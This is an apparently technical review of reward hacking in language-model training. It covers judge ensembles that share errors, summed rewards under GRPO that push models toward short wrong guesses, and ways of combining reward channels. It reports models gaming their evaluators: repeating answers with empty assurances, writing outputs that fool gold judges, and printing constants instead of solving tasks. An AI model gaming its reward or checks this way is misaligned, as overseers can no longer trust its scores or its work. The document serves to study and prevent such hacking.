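The off-topic answer beats the honest one under the mean, because a single extreme score outweighs two sensible ones. It loses under the worst case and the penalty. But the padded answer beats the honest one under all three rules. Its scores vary exactly as much as the honest answer's, so no value of λ can reverse their order.

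Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this limit applies to every rule that uses only the judges' scores. Suppose the padded answer is really worth −1, so all three judges overrate it by about 3. An answer worth 2 that the judges rated almost correctly would receive the same three scores. No rule can tell the two cases apart from the scores alone, so the designer needs outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key.

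### Large benefits with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels and combined five that differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

The first experiments used the ensembles for best-of-N selection, with up to 12,500 candidate answers. All three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The gold score never fell as the number of candidates grew under the worst-case rule or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy.

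Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement among the reward models reduced hacking, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving the trained model away from its original behavior. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large to stop the hacking, which considerably limited performance.

The design favors ensembles in one respect. The gold model defines which answers are good, so if the small models copied a bias from it, an answer that exploited the bias would count as an improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, describes a similar problem in a later experiment. Models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate gold judge, and these answers reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

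### Hacks that survived with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and found smaller benefits. They compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. In one test, the reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model rated the selected summaries above the original model's on 90% of prompts for the ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

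The ranking was the same in reinforcement learning. With single reward models, the larger model's score often fell while the training reward rose. This also happened with many of the ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, but much less often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The combination rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and the mean was usually about as good as any other rule.

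Even the better ensembles failed to prevent five hacks, which the researchers found by examining the outputs:

- **Lists:** When the reward was for helpfulness, about half the assistant's answers became lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- **Long summaries:** When the reward was for summary quality, summaries grew to about twice their original length.
- **Copying:** The same summaries copied more from the original post, and the longest stretch of shared text doubled.
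- **Short summaries:** When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became much shorter.
- **Missing numbers:** The same summaries left out figures, which made them less specific and so harder to get wrong.

The preference data contained only weak hints of some of these patterns. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and training pushed length far beyond anything they had seen. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about borderline cases but too little about examples far from their training data. Training can therefore push the agent toward outputs that every judge gets wrong in the same way.

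An error shared by most of the judges can be enough to skew their average. When the researchers trained against each of the five reward models separately, the list format reached about 50% with only three of them. It reached the same level when they trained against the mean of all five.

A related method, which takes less compute than an ensemble, averages the weights of several networks to make one reward model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that their version reduced hacking more than ordinary ensembles did, although the gold score still declined after its peak.

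### Language models as judges

Many developers now ask general-purpose language models to judge answers, which makes it easy to assemble a panel from different companies. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether such a panel resists hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator did not see the right answer.

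When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer many times and to write empty assurances that it was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging log-probabilities gives a single low score more influence than ordinary averaging does, which makes this failure stronger evidence against ensembles. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logs gives only 0.29. The hack succeeded anyway because most of the evaluators gave high scores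 to the same empty reasoning. However, one of the four was the model in training, so a panel of four outside judges might have resisted the hack somewhat longer.

Showing the evaluator some correct answers worked much better than adding three judges. When it saw the answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable. Even 1% prevented the collapse, though accuracy declined slightly.

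Different judges can also reject the same good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. The researchers set the judges' thresholds high because the models never learned to abstain with lenient judges. At those thresholds, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic.

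The training set of 750 questions contained only twelve such capitals that the model could already name, but the judges' verdicts on them had a large effect. After training, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, refused 89–98% of unseen questions about former capitals it had been able to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know," it still gave the right capital for about 95% of the questions it had refused.

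A panel did not solve the problem, because judges from different laboratories made the same mistake. When one of four judges from four laboratories rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the resulting models refused to answer 85–95% of the questions about former capitals. Requiring every judge to approve would have made this error worse. Overall accuracy and the rate of abstention did not reveal the damage, because the models abstained less on other questions.

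### How often language models err together

Direct measurements suggest that these failures are typical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that two models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9% of the questions both missed. More accurate models made more similar errors, so better judges will not necessarily be more independent.

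Kohli's panel of nine judges, which had to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; with independent judges, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some items are harder for every judge, but this explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

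Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each company slightly reduced the number of independent votes the panel was worth. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Human raters were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth four to six independent votes.

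The pattern also appears when models answer questions instead of judging answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model got 90.5% right.

Measuring how often pairs of models err together can underestimate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. The sample of shared failures is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, 3.0–8.1%, lies above the prediction.

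Comparing judges only in pairs can fail to show whether a bad output fools all of them. Suppose two panels of three judges each evaluate four bad outputs. In the first panel, one output passes all three judges, and each of the other outputs passes a different single judge. In the second panel, three outputs each pass a different pair of judges, and the fourth passes none. In both panels, every judge passes two outputs and every pair of judges passes one output together, but only the first panel has an output that fools all three judges.

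### Where ensembles help

Ensembles can still help. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models score 32 candidate answers to each of 120 math problems. The candidates came from a weak model, and only about 3% of them were correct. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single reward model achieved on average. The chosen answers' scores were also less inflated. But a perfect reward model would have picked a correct answer on about 37% of the problems. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean.

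When the members of an ensemble really differ, much of the benefit comes from that diversity. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model when average quality was the same. The ensembles with different pretraining also beat those with shared pretraining. In both cases, the gain came from members that failed on different inputs. Adding a weak judge can still make a panel worse, as the Colombian law result shows.

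A panel can also be useful outside training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model against one judge, which graded answers using a list of criteria (a rubric). Three stronger judges from different companies then graded the same answers, and a criterion counted as met only if all three agreed that it was. The gap between the two scores measured how far the model had exploited the training judge's mistakes.

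Such a panel can still miss whatever the rubric leaves out, because all the judges read the same rubric. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case where a strong judge applied its criteria fairly accurately throughout training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### How to test judges for independence

A designer can measure shared errors before training by using a set of outputs known to be bad. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a matched answer that contains one of 13 kinds of hack. A single overall error rate is not enough, because the reward models' errors vary with the kind of hack. On one kind of fake authority, one of eight reward models preferred the good answer in 98% of pairs and another in only 34%, so those two might complement each other. On one kind of broken reasoning,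 none of the eight preferred the good answer in more than 79% of pairs.

A general set of hacks will miss those specific to the task, so the designer should add some that the agent itself produces. The designer can briefly train a copy of the agent against each judge, then have people pick out the bad answers that score well. The lists and missing numbers that Eisenstein and colleagues found would have been hard to anticipate, but they were easy to see once training produced them.

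The designer then records which judges pass each bad output and compares the joint pass rate with the product of the individual pass rates. Suppose judge A has two possible partners and the test uses 1,000 bad outputs.

| Panel | Individual pass rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10% and 10% | 1% | 6% |
| A and C | 10% and 15% | 1.5% | 2% |

Judge C is less accurate than judge B but works better with A, because A and C together pass only a third as many bad outputs as A and B. For a larger panel, the designer should count the bad outputs that pass every judge instead of estimating the number from pairs. If the panel decides by majority or by the mean, the designer should count every bad output that passes under that rule. Comparing the judges separately for each kind of hack also helps, since two judges can look independent overall and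 still share one serious weakness.

Even if none of 1,000 bad outputs passes every judge, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or about 30 successful hacks among 10,000 bad strategies. The designer should also run the judges on good outputs, including unusual ones, to find mistakes they share, like the one about former capitals.

Training can reinforce a hack only after the agent produces it, so the hack that passes most often is not always the most dangerous. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied the rate at which a judge passed each kind of bad output by the rate at which the model produced it before training. In all 12 of the main runs where hacking occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The pass rate alone predicted the first exploit in only six of those runs. A designer with several judges can do the same calculation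 using the rate at which all of them pass each kind of output.

These rates change as the agent learns. *Checking the Checkers* reports that as a model trained against a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge got wrong grew from 39% to 65%. The test therefore needs repeating with outputs from later in training. People should also check some of the cases on which the judges agree, because judges can share a mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two language models agreed on 93.6% of their verdicts about whether an agent had hacked its task, but their shared verdict matched a human's on only 18 of 23 deliberately difficult cases.

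If the joint pass rate is too high, the designer should look for a judge that differs in its training data, its method or the evidence it uses. Choosing a judge only because another company made it is a poor substitute. To judge a summary, the designer might combine a reward model trained on human preferences, a program that checks whether the summary includes the important figures from the source, and a language model that compares each claim with the source.

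Giving judges different evidence probably matters most for keeping them from making the same mistakes. Yue and Vance's Qwen judge, working without the correct answers, led Llama to refuse 42% of the questions about former capitals that it knew how to answer, even when the judge accepted as many answers overall as an answer key would. When the same judge could see the correct answers, Llama refused none of those questions.

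## Find the channel that is easiest to earn: how summed rewards are hacked

Training an agent on the sum of several complementary reward channels can push it to pursue only one of them if that one is much easier to earn than the rest. This can happen even when every channel measures exactly what it should.

### A sum that prefers the wrong action

Li and colleagues analyze a small model of this problem, with a primary and an auxiliary channel that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The agent chooses among three actions. The auxiliary action, such as a quick guess, always earns the auxiliary reward and also earns the primary reward with probability η, which they call the compatibility of the channels. The primary action, such as careful reasoning, earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, which they call the primary success rate, and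 nothing with probability 1 − ρ. The third action earns nothing.

Suppose η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9, and the true reward is 0.9 for correctness plus 0.1 for brevity. The table compares the possible outcomes of guessing with those of careful reasoning.

| Case | Probability | Sum for guessing | Sum for reasoning | True reward for guessing | True reward for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either action earns both rewards | 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
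| Reasoning would be correct but long | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning would fail | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

Guessing earns a higher summed reward than reasoning (1.10 versus 1.01), although reasoning earns a higher true reward (0.83 versus 0.19). A short wrong answer and a long correct one both add 1 to the sum, so the action that earns its point more reliably scores higher. Guessing never scores less than reasoning and scores more whenever reasoning fails, which gives it a lead of (1 − η)(1 − ρ) = 0.09.

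Li and colleagues prove that training in this model ends with the agent always guessing, even if it begins by mostly reasoning. The theorem covers GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training method in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. It makes four assumptions:

- The combination rule is symmetric, so swapping the values of the two channels does not change the reward.
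- Raising a channel never lowers the reward, and earning one channel pays more than earning neither.
- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- Every update equals the average update, without the random variation that comes from sampling answers.

The theorem describes where training ends, but getting there may take a very long time. In a simulation with the values above, the agent starts by reasoning 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. At first it reasons more often, because reasoning earns more than doing nothing. It then shifts to guessing, and after about 10,000 updates it guesses 99% of the time. The true reward rises and then falls. With η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and an agent that rarely guesses at the start, the same change takes about a million updates.

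The model also holds ρ fixed, but real training can make a language model better at the task or teach it to reason briefly. The theorem therefore shows that valid channels can produce this failure, not that every summed reward will.

### Why GRPO widens the lead

GRPO turns each answer's reward rᵢ into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

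Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem and one of them is short. The summed reward is 1 for the short answer and 0 for the others. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the short answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33 = 2.65. A single correct answer among seven long failures would get the same advantage. Reducing the brevity reward to 0.1 would not help here, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion.

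Without the brevity reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *COPO* that every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group score alike, and that small language models often get every answer in a group wrong. Correctness then gives no guidance on hard problems, so the model learns only to write shorter answers.

The lead also compounds, because GRPO changes the probability of an action more when the agent takes it more often. Once nearly all answers are short, recovery becomes difficult. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight are short and the eighth is long and correct. Each short answer earns at least 1 and the long one earns exactly 1, so the long answer's advantage can never be positive. Training would encourage only reasoning that fit within the length limit.

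Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the failure but is not necessary for it. The theorem also covers Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without that step. In the simulation, Dr. GRPO took about twice as many updates to reach the same point, and in the experiments on real models it mostly failed in the same way.

### Collapse in mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues then trained language models for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems and on programming tasks. The primary reward was always for correctness, and each test added one auxiliary reward. In mathematics, the auxiliary reward was for answers under 200 tokens or for any negative final answer. In programming, it was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or in under 3 milliseconds, and no correct program met the 3-millisecond limit. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems for which at least one of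 four attempts was correct.

| Model | Auxiliary reward | Before training | Correctness alone | Sum of both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 200 tokens | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 200 tokens | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 60 ms | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
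| Qwen3-4B | Under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 3 ms | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. A single attempt was correct 20.7% of the time, and three more attempts raised the success rate only to 22.0%, so the model was probably making nearly the same guess each time. With the correctness reward alone, the model reached 63.4%. That is a fairer benchmark than the 7.6% it scored before training, when its answers averaged 497 tokens and the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off.

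In programming, adding a speed reward cut the average runtime of the smaller model's programs to 12 milliseconds, from 359 with correctness alone, but some of these programs printed a constant without reading their input. For the larger model, the speed reward raised the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human reference solution from 16.4% to 20.1%.

The rewards for brevity and for running in under 60 milliseconds are the better test of whether valid channels can cause a collapse. The rewards for negative answers and for programs too fast to be correct mainly show what happens when a designer adds a flawed channel, since nobody wants either for its own sake.

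Accuracy can also collapse late in training. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, matched the accuracy of correctness-only training for most of a run that rewarded negative answers, but then fell to 4.4%. When Li and colleagues summed rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the two smaller models learned to exploit the brevity reward first and the negative-answer reward next. Both ended with accuracy below 2%.

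### The easiest channel may look rare at first

In the mathematics experiments, counting how often the untrained model earned each reward would have identified the wrong channel as the easiest. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 4.9% of problems correctly but wrote only 1.1% of its answers in under 200 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B also earned the correctness reward more often than the brevity reward.

The outcome depended on how reliably the model could earn each reward. A model that writes only a final answer earns the brevity reward on every problem, whereas even Qwen3-4B trained on correctness alone was right only 50.3% of the time. It is therefore useful to estimate how often an agent could earn each reward if it were optimized for that reward alone.

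A designer can then compare the total reward of an agent that pursues only the easy channel with that of an agent that does the task. On held-out problems, the Qwen3-4B model trained on correctness alone was right 50.3% of the time and brief 19.9% of the time, for an average sum of 0.702. The model that guessed was right 20.7% of the time and always brief, for an average sum of 1.207. The reward is unsafe if the easy strategy earns more, and may still be unsafe if it earns less, because averages don't show the hard problems on which GRPO learns only from the easy channel.

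### Format, length and accuracy

A generous length limit does not necessarily prevent the problem. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained another version of Qwen3-4B on three equally weighted rewards: accuracy, format and length. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the correct markers. The length reward stayed at its maximum up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, so it did not penalize fairly long solutions.

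Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Answers became much shorter, and most of them were wrong but properly formatted.

The likely reason is that an unfinished solution loses all three rewards, because it is too long, lacks the closing markers and contains no final answer. Suppose each reward is worth 1. A quick guess that always satisfies format and length and is correct 10% of the time earns 2.1 on average. Careful reasoning that is correct 80% of the time when it finishes earns an average of 2.8 per finished attempt. If an unfinished attempt earns nothing, reasoning beats guessing only when it finishes more than 2.1/2.8 = 75% of the time. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B earned only 26% of the possible length reward before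 training.

Training lowered the model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, and its accuracy on AIME from 26.0% to 6.8%.

The same summed reward helped a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, whose average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9% while its format score rose from 19.9% to 97.8%. This model had little accuracy to lose, and learning to finish its answers in the required format probably earned it credit for more of them. Its AIME accuracy fell, but only from 0.6% to zero.

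Yuan and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they rewarded models for correct answers and good citations. Answers from both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B became more correct on one set of questions, but less correct on the other, even as their citations there improved. In one case, the model cited a document that named the person the question asked about, but its answer described a government department and never gave the name.

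A third test used scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tended to rise together, and training on their sum improved all three. But the same reward model supplied the scores in training and testing, so the test could not reveal a flaw in that model. Most of these results come from single runs.

Changing the training method made a large difference. When Yuan and colleagues used PPO, an older method that does not compare answers within a group, the same three rewards left Qwen3-4B with an average accuracy of 54.3%. This fits the argument that GRPO makes the problem worse. However, PPO raised the total reward much less, so the model may just have been learning the shortcut more slowly.

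### Training can miss the sum's own best result

Guessing maximizes the sum in the two-action model, but in the brevity experiment, Qwen3-4B could have earned more by reasoning briefly. Li and colleagues trained another copy that received credit for brevity only when its answer was correct. On held-out problems, 33.2% of that copy's answers were both correct and brief. If it had stopped just short of 200 tokens and guessed on the remaining problems, all its answers would have been brief and at least about a third would have been correct. Its sum would have been at least about 1.33, compared with 1.207 for the model that always guessed.

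Yuan and colleagues' results show the same thing more directly. Qwen3-4B ended up with higher average scores for accuracy, format and length when a rule adjusted the weights during training than when it was trained on the fixed sum. That model would also have scored higher on the fixed sum, but training on the fixed sum did not produce it.

Whether a model hacks a summed reward may depend on chance. Li and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for correctness and for answers under 128 tokens. When they summed the two rewards, the model learned to reason within the limit and kept an accuracy of at least 55%. They also tried a second rule that, for rewards of 0 or 1, gives the same GRPO advantages as the sum. In that run, the model collapsed to guessing without reasoning, with an accuracy below 30%. Since the two rules are equivalent in training, the difference probably came from random variation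 between the runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that a summed reward is safe.

### The channel with the largest spread

A channel can also dominate a sum because its scores vary more than the others. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely the advantage follows each channel in a very large group. If the channels are uncorrelated, the correlation between channel i and the advantage is

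σᵢ/σ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that channel and σ is the standard deviation of the sum.

Suppose a translation model receives an accuracy score with a standard deviation of 1 and an independent readability score with a standard deviation of 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) = 5.10, so the advantage has a correlation of 1/5.10 = 0.20 with accuracy and 5/5.10 = 0.98 with readability. The table shows the effect on two translations, with scores measured relative to the group average.

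| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate, slightly hard to read | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| Very inaccurate, fairly easy to read | −2 | +5 | +3 | +0.59 |

Training discourages the accurate translation and encourages the inaccurate one. If both channels had a standard deviation of 1, the accurate translation would score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the inaccurate one −2 + 1 = −1, which reverses the order. The designer may have chosen equal weights, but the units of the scores determine how much each channel counts.

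This effect can make the agent favor an easy channel even more. A reward of 0 or 1 that the agent earns with probability p has variance p(1 − p). If answers are correct 5% of the time and short 50% of the time, the correctness reward has variance 0.0475 and the brevity reward 0.25. If the two rewards are independent, correctness contributes only 16% of the total variance.

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, and during training the model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and received a readability score of 0.99. A separate language-model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

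The readability score was also at fault, because it rewarded English when it was meant to score Japanese. Unequal variances seem to have made this flaw much more damaging. When the same model translated into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese. A penalty for using the wrong language cut this to 1.2%, and the judge then preferred the trained model 71.5% of the time.

The channel with the largest variance is not always the easiest to earn or the least important. In a test on general instructions, a reward model's quality score dominated a reward for appropriate length, and the responses did worse on length. Equalizing the variances does not solve the problem of an easy channel either. When Li and colleagues tried Ichihara and colleagues' method, correctness still collapsed.

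### An agent with five summed rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching a document collection. Its reward was

F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions.

F1 measures how much the answer's words overlap with the correct answer's. Grounding measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer. The other three terms penalize searching too much, repeating searches and writing malformed commands. The agent could earn the grounding reward and avoid all three penalties even if its answer was wrong.

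Verma's timeline shows that accuracy began falling before the run collapsed around step 1302, which is when Verma says reward and accuracy split. Exact-match accuracy fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to about 19.9% at step 1000, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. By step 1000, the agent was making about one search per question, and its grounding score was about 88%. An agent that searched once and answered from whatever the search returned would produce this pattern.

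Verma first suspected that the agent was running out of space and doubled the maximum length, but the collapse returned at step 1416. The length limit is therefore an unlikely cause, though this does not prove that summing the rewards was responsible. Verma also found that the outputs of several versions of the agent became less varied than training needs, which can cause a collapse by itself. The size of the earlier decline is also uncertain, because many of the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset.

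Extra rewards can also keep training from collapsing. In a later comparison, Verma trained one agent on F1 alone, and it searched excessively and its training collapsed by about step 600. Training on the five-part sum did not collapse, although that agent performed worse than one that earned the extra rewards only for correct answers. Verma's explanation is that the other channels still give the agent something to learn when F1 no longer distinguishes its answers. The same property teaches a model to write short wrong answers on hard problems, so whether it helps or harms training depends on whether the extra channels reward behavior that is useful for the task.

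### Is this hacking or a bad trade-off?

Someone could object that these agents did exactly what the designer asked. A sum with equal weights rewards a short answer as much as a correct one. If the agent gives up correct answers to write shorter ones, the designer chose the wrong weights, and calling the result a hack blames the agent for the designer's mistake. Researchers in multi-objective learning usually take this view and treat every objective as one the designer may legitimately trade for another.

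The agent did follow its reward, as the objection says, but this can't settle the question because every reward hack does the same. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess also follows its reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition compares the proxy with the true reward, so somebody has to specify the true reward independently of the sum.

In the two-action model, suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum with weight w_P on the primary channel and w_A on the auxiliary one. Reasoning then beats guessing by

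(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A).

Training on the unweighted sum leads to guessing, so it counts as hacking exactly when ρw_P > w_A. The table again uses η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9.

| True weight on correctness | True weight on brevity | True reward for reasoning | True reward for guessing | Is guessing a hack? | Primary success rate above which it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.19 | Yes | 0.11 |
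| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | Yes | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.55 | No | Never |

An owner who values the two equally has no reason to object, because the sum matches the true reward. Even an owner who gives correctness nine times the weight should prefer a guess when careful reasoning succeeds less than 11% of the time. The same collapse can therefore be a hack for a capable model but a reasonable choice for a weak one. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems that were very hard for it. The model reached 20.1% accuracy when trained on correctness alone, and 17.2% when trained on the sum, with answers of about eight tokens.

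The Qwen3-4B brevity experiment meets the definition if the true reward is correctness. The model trained on the sum had a higher combined reward than the model trained on correctness alone (1.207 versus 0.702) but lower accuracy (20.7% versus 50.3%). The experiment can't settle Li and colleagues' stricter test, which concerns only policies that maximize the sum, because guessing did not maximize it. The runs that rewarded negative answers come much closer to meeting the stricter test, but they used a flawed channel. The proof that valid channels can meet the test comes from the two-action model.

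The trade-off explanation also fits the brevity result poorly. Giving brevity too much weight in the sum would explain why the model gave up accuracy for brevity, but not why it stopped at a policy with a lower total reward than an available alternative. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B scored lower on all three channels than it could have, so it gained nothing in return for the lost accuracy.

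The objection also assumes that a correct exchange rate exists. Many owners value brevity only in a correct answer. They might value any wrong answer at 0, a long correct one at 1 and a short correct one at 1.2. No weighted sum can reproduce these values, because any positive weight on brevity also rewards short wrong answers. A designer can find this out before training by writing down the value of each combination of success and failure and comparing it with the reward that combination would receive.

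## Choose the rule that combines the channels

A sum fails when it gives an easy auxiliary reward as much weight as the main task. The obvious remedy is to combine the rewards differently, and Li and colleagues compared several rules on the same models and mathematics problems. In the table, P is 1 for a correct answer, and A is 1 when the answer earns the auxiliary reward, either for brevity (under 200 tokens) or for a negative final answer. The scores are again pass@4 (success in at least one of four attempts).

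| Rule | Reward | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Brevity, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answers, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | P | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal sum | P + A | 0.220 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Smaller auxiliary weight | 0.9P + 0.1A | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | min(P, A) | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Constraint | P + νA, where ν adjusts during training | 0.222 | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
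| Per-channel normalization (MO-GRPO) | P and A standardized separately, then added | 0.217 | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG) | P(1 + A)/2 | 0.581 | 0.453 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

With the brevity reward, every rule except TAG left Qwen3-4B writing guesses of about nine tokens. Those rules scored between 0.213 and 0.222, a spread within the measurement noise of about 0.02. With the reward for negative answers, the ranking of the rules depends on the model. The 0.9 to 0.1 weighting nearly matched rewarding correctness alone on the larger model but collapsed on the smaller one. Taking the minimum collapsed on the larger model and worked on the smaller one, though it didn't come as close to correctness alone.

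### Smaller auxiliary weights

Under GRPO, reducing the weight on an auxiliary channel often has no effect on how strongly the agent optimizes for that channel, because GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group of answers.

Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, four of them short, and brevity has weight w. The short answers earn w and the long ones earn 0, so the mean is w/2. Every reward lies w/2 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also w/2. The advantages are

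(w − w/2)/(w/2) = +1 for each short answer, and (0 − w/2)/(w/2) = −1 for each long one.

The weight cancels, so training pushes toward short answers equally hard whether w is 0.5 or 0.001.

The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. Suppose one of the four long answers is correct. With equal weights, it and the short wrong answers all get an advantage of +0.77. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the correct answer gets +2.61 and the short wrong ones get −0.22. A small weight on brevity therefore keeps training from rewarding short wrong answers as much as correct ones on problems that the model can sometimes solve. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved only 7.6% of the problems in four attempts, so most of its early groups probably contained no correct answer.

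Li and colleagues calculated which weights are safe in their two-action model when no answer can earn both rewards. If careful reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight leads the agent to reason. At 50%, the auxiliary weight must be below about 0.5 or 0.3 of the primary weight, depending on the agent's initial behavior. At 20% or below, even an auxiliary weight one-thousandth of the primary weight leads the agent to guess. Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for all of them. When the researchers varied the weight on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, every run ended at 2–3% accuracy, compared with 31% when they rewarded only correctness.

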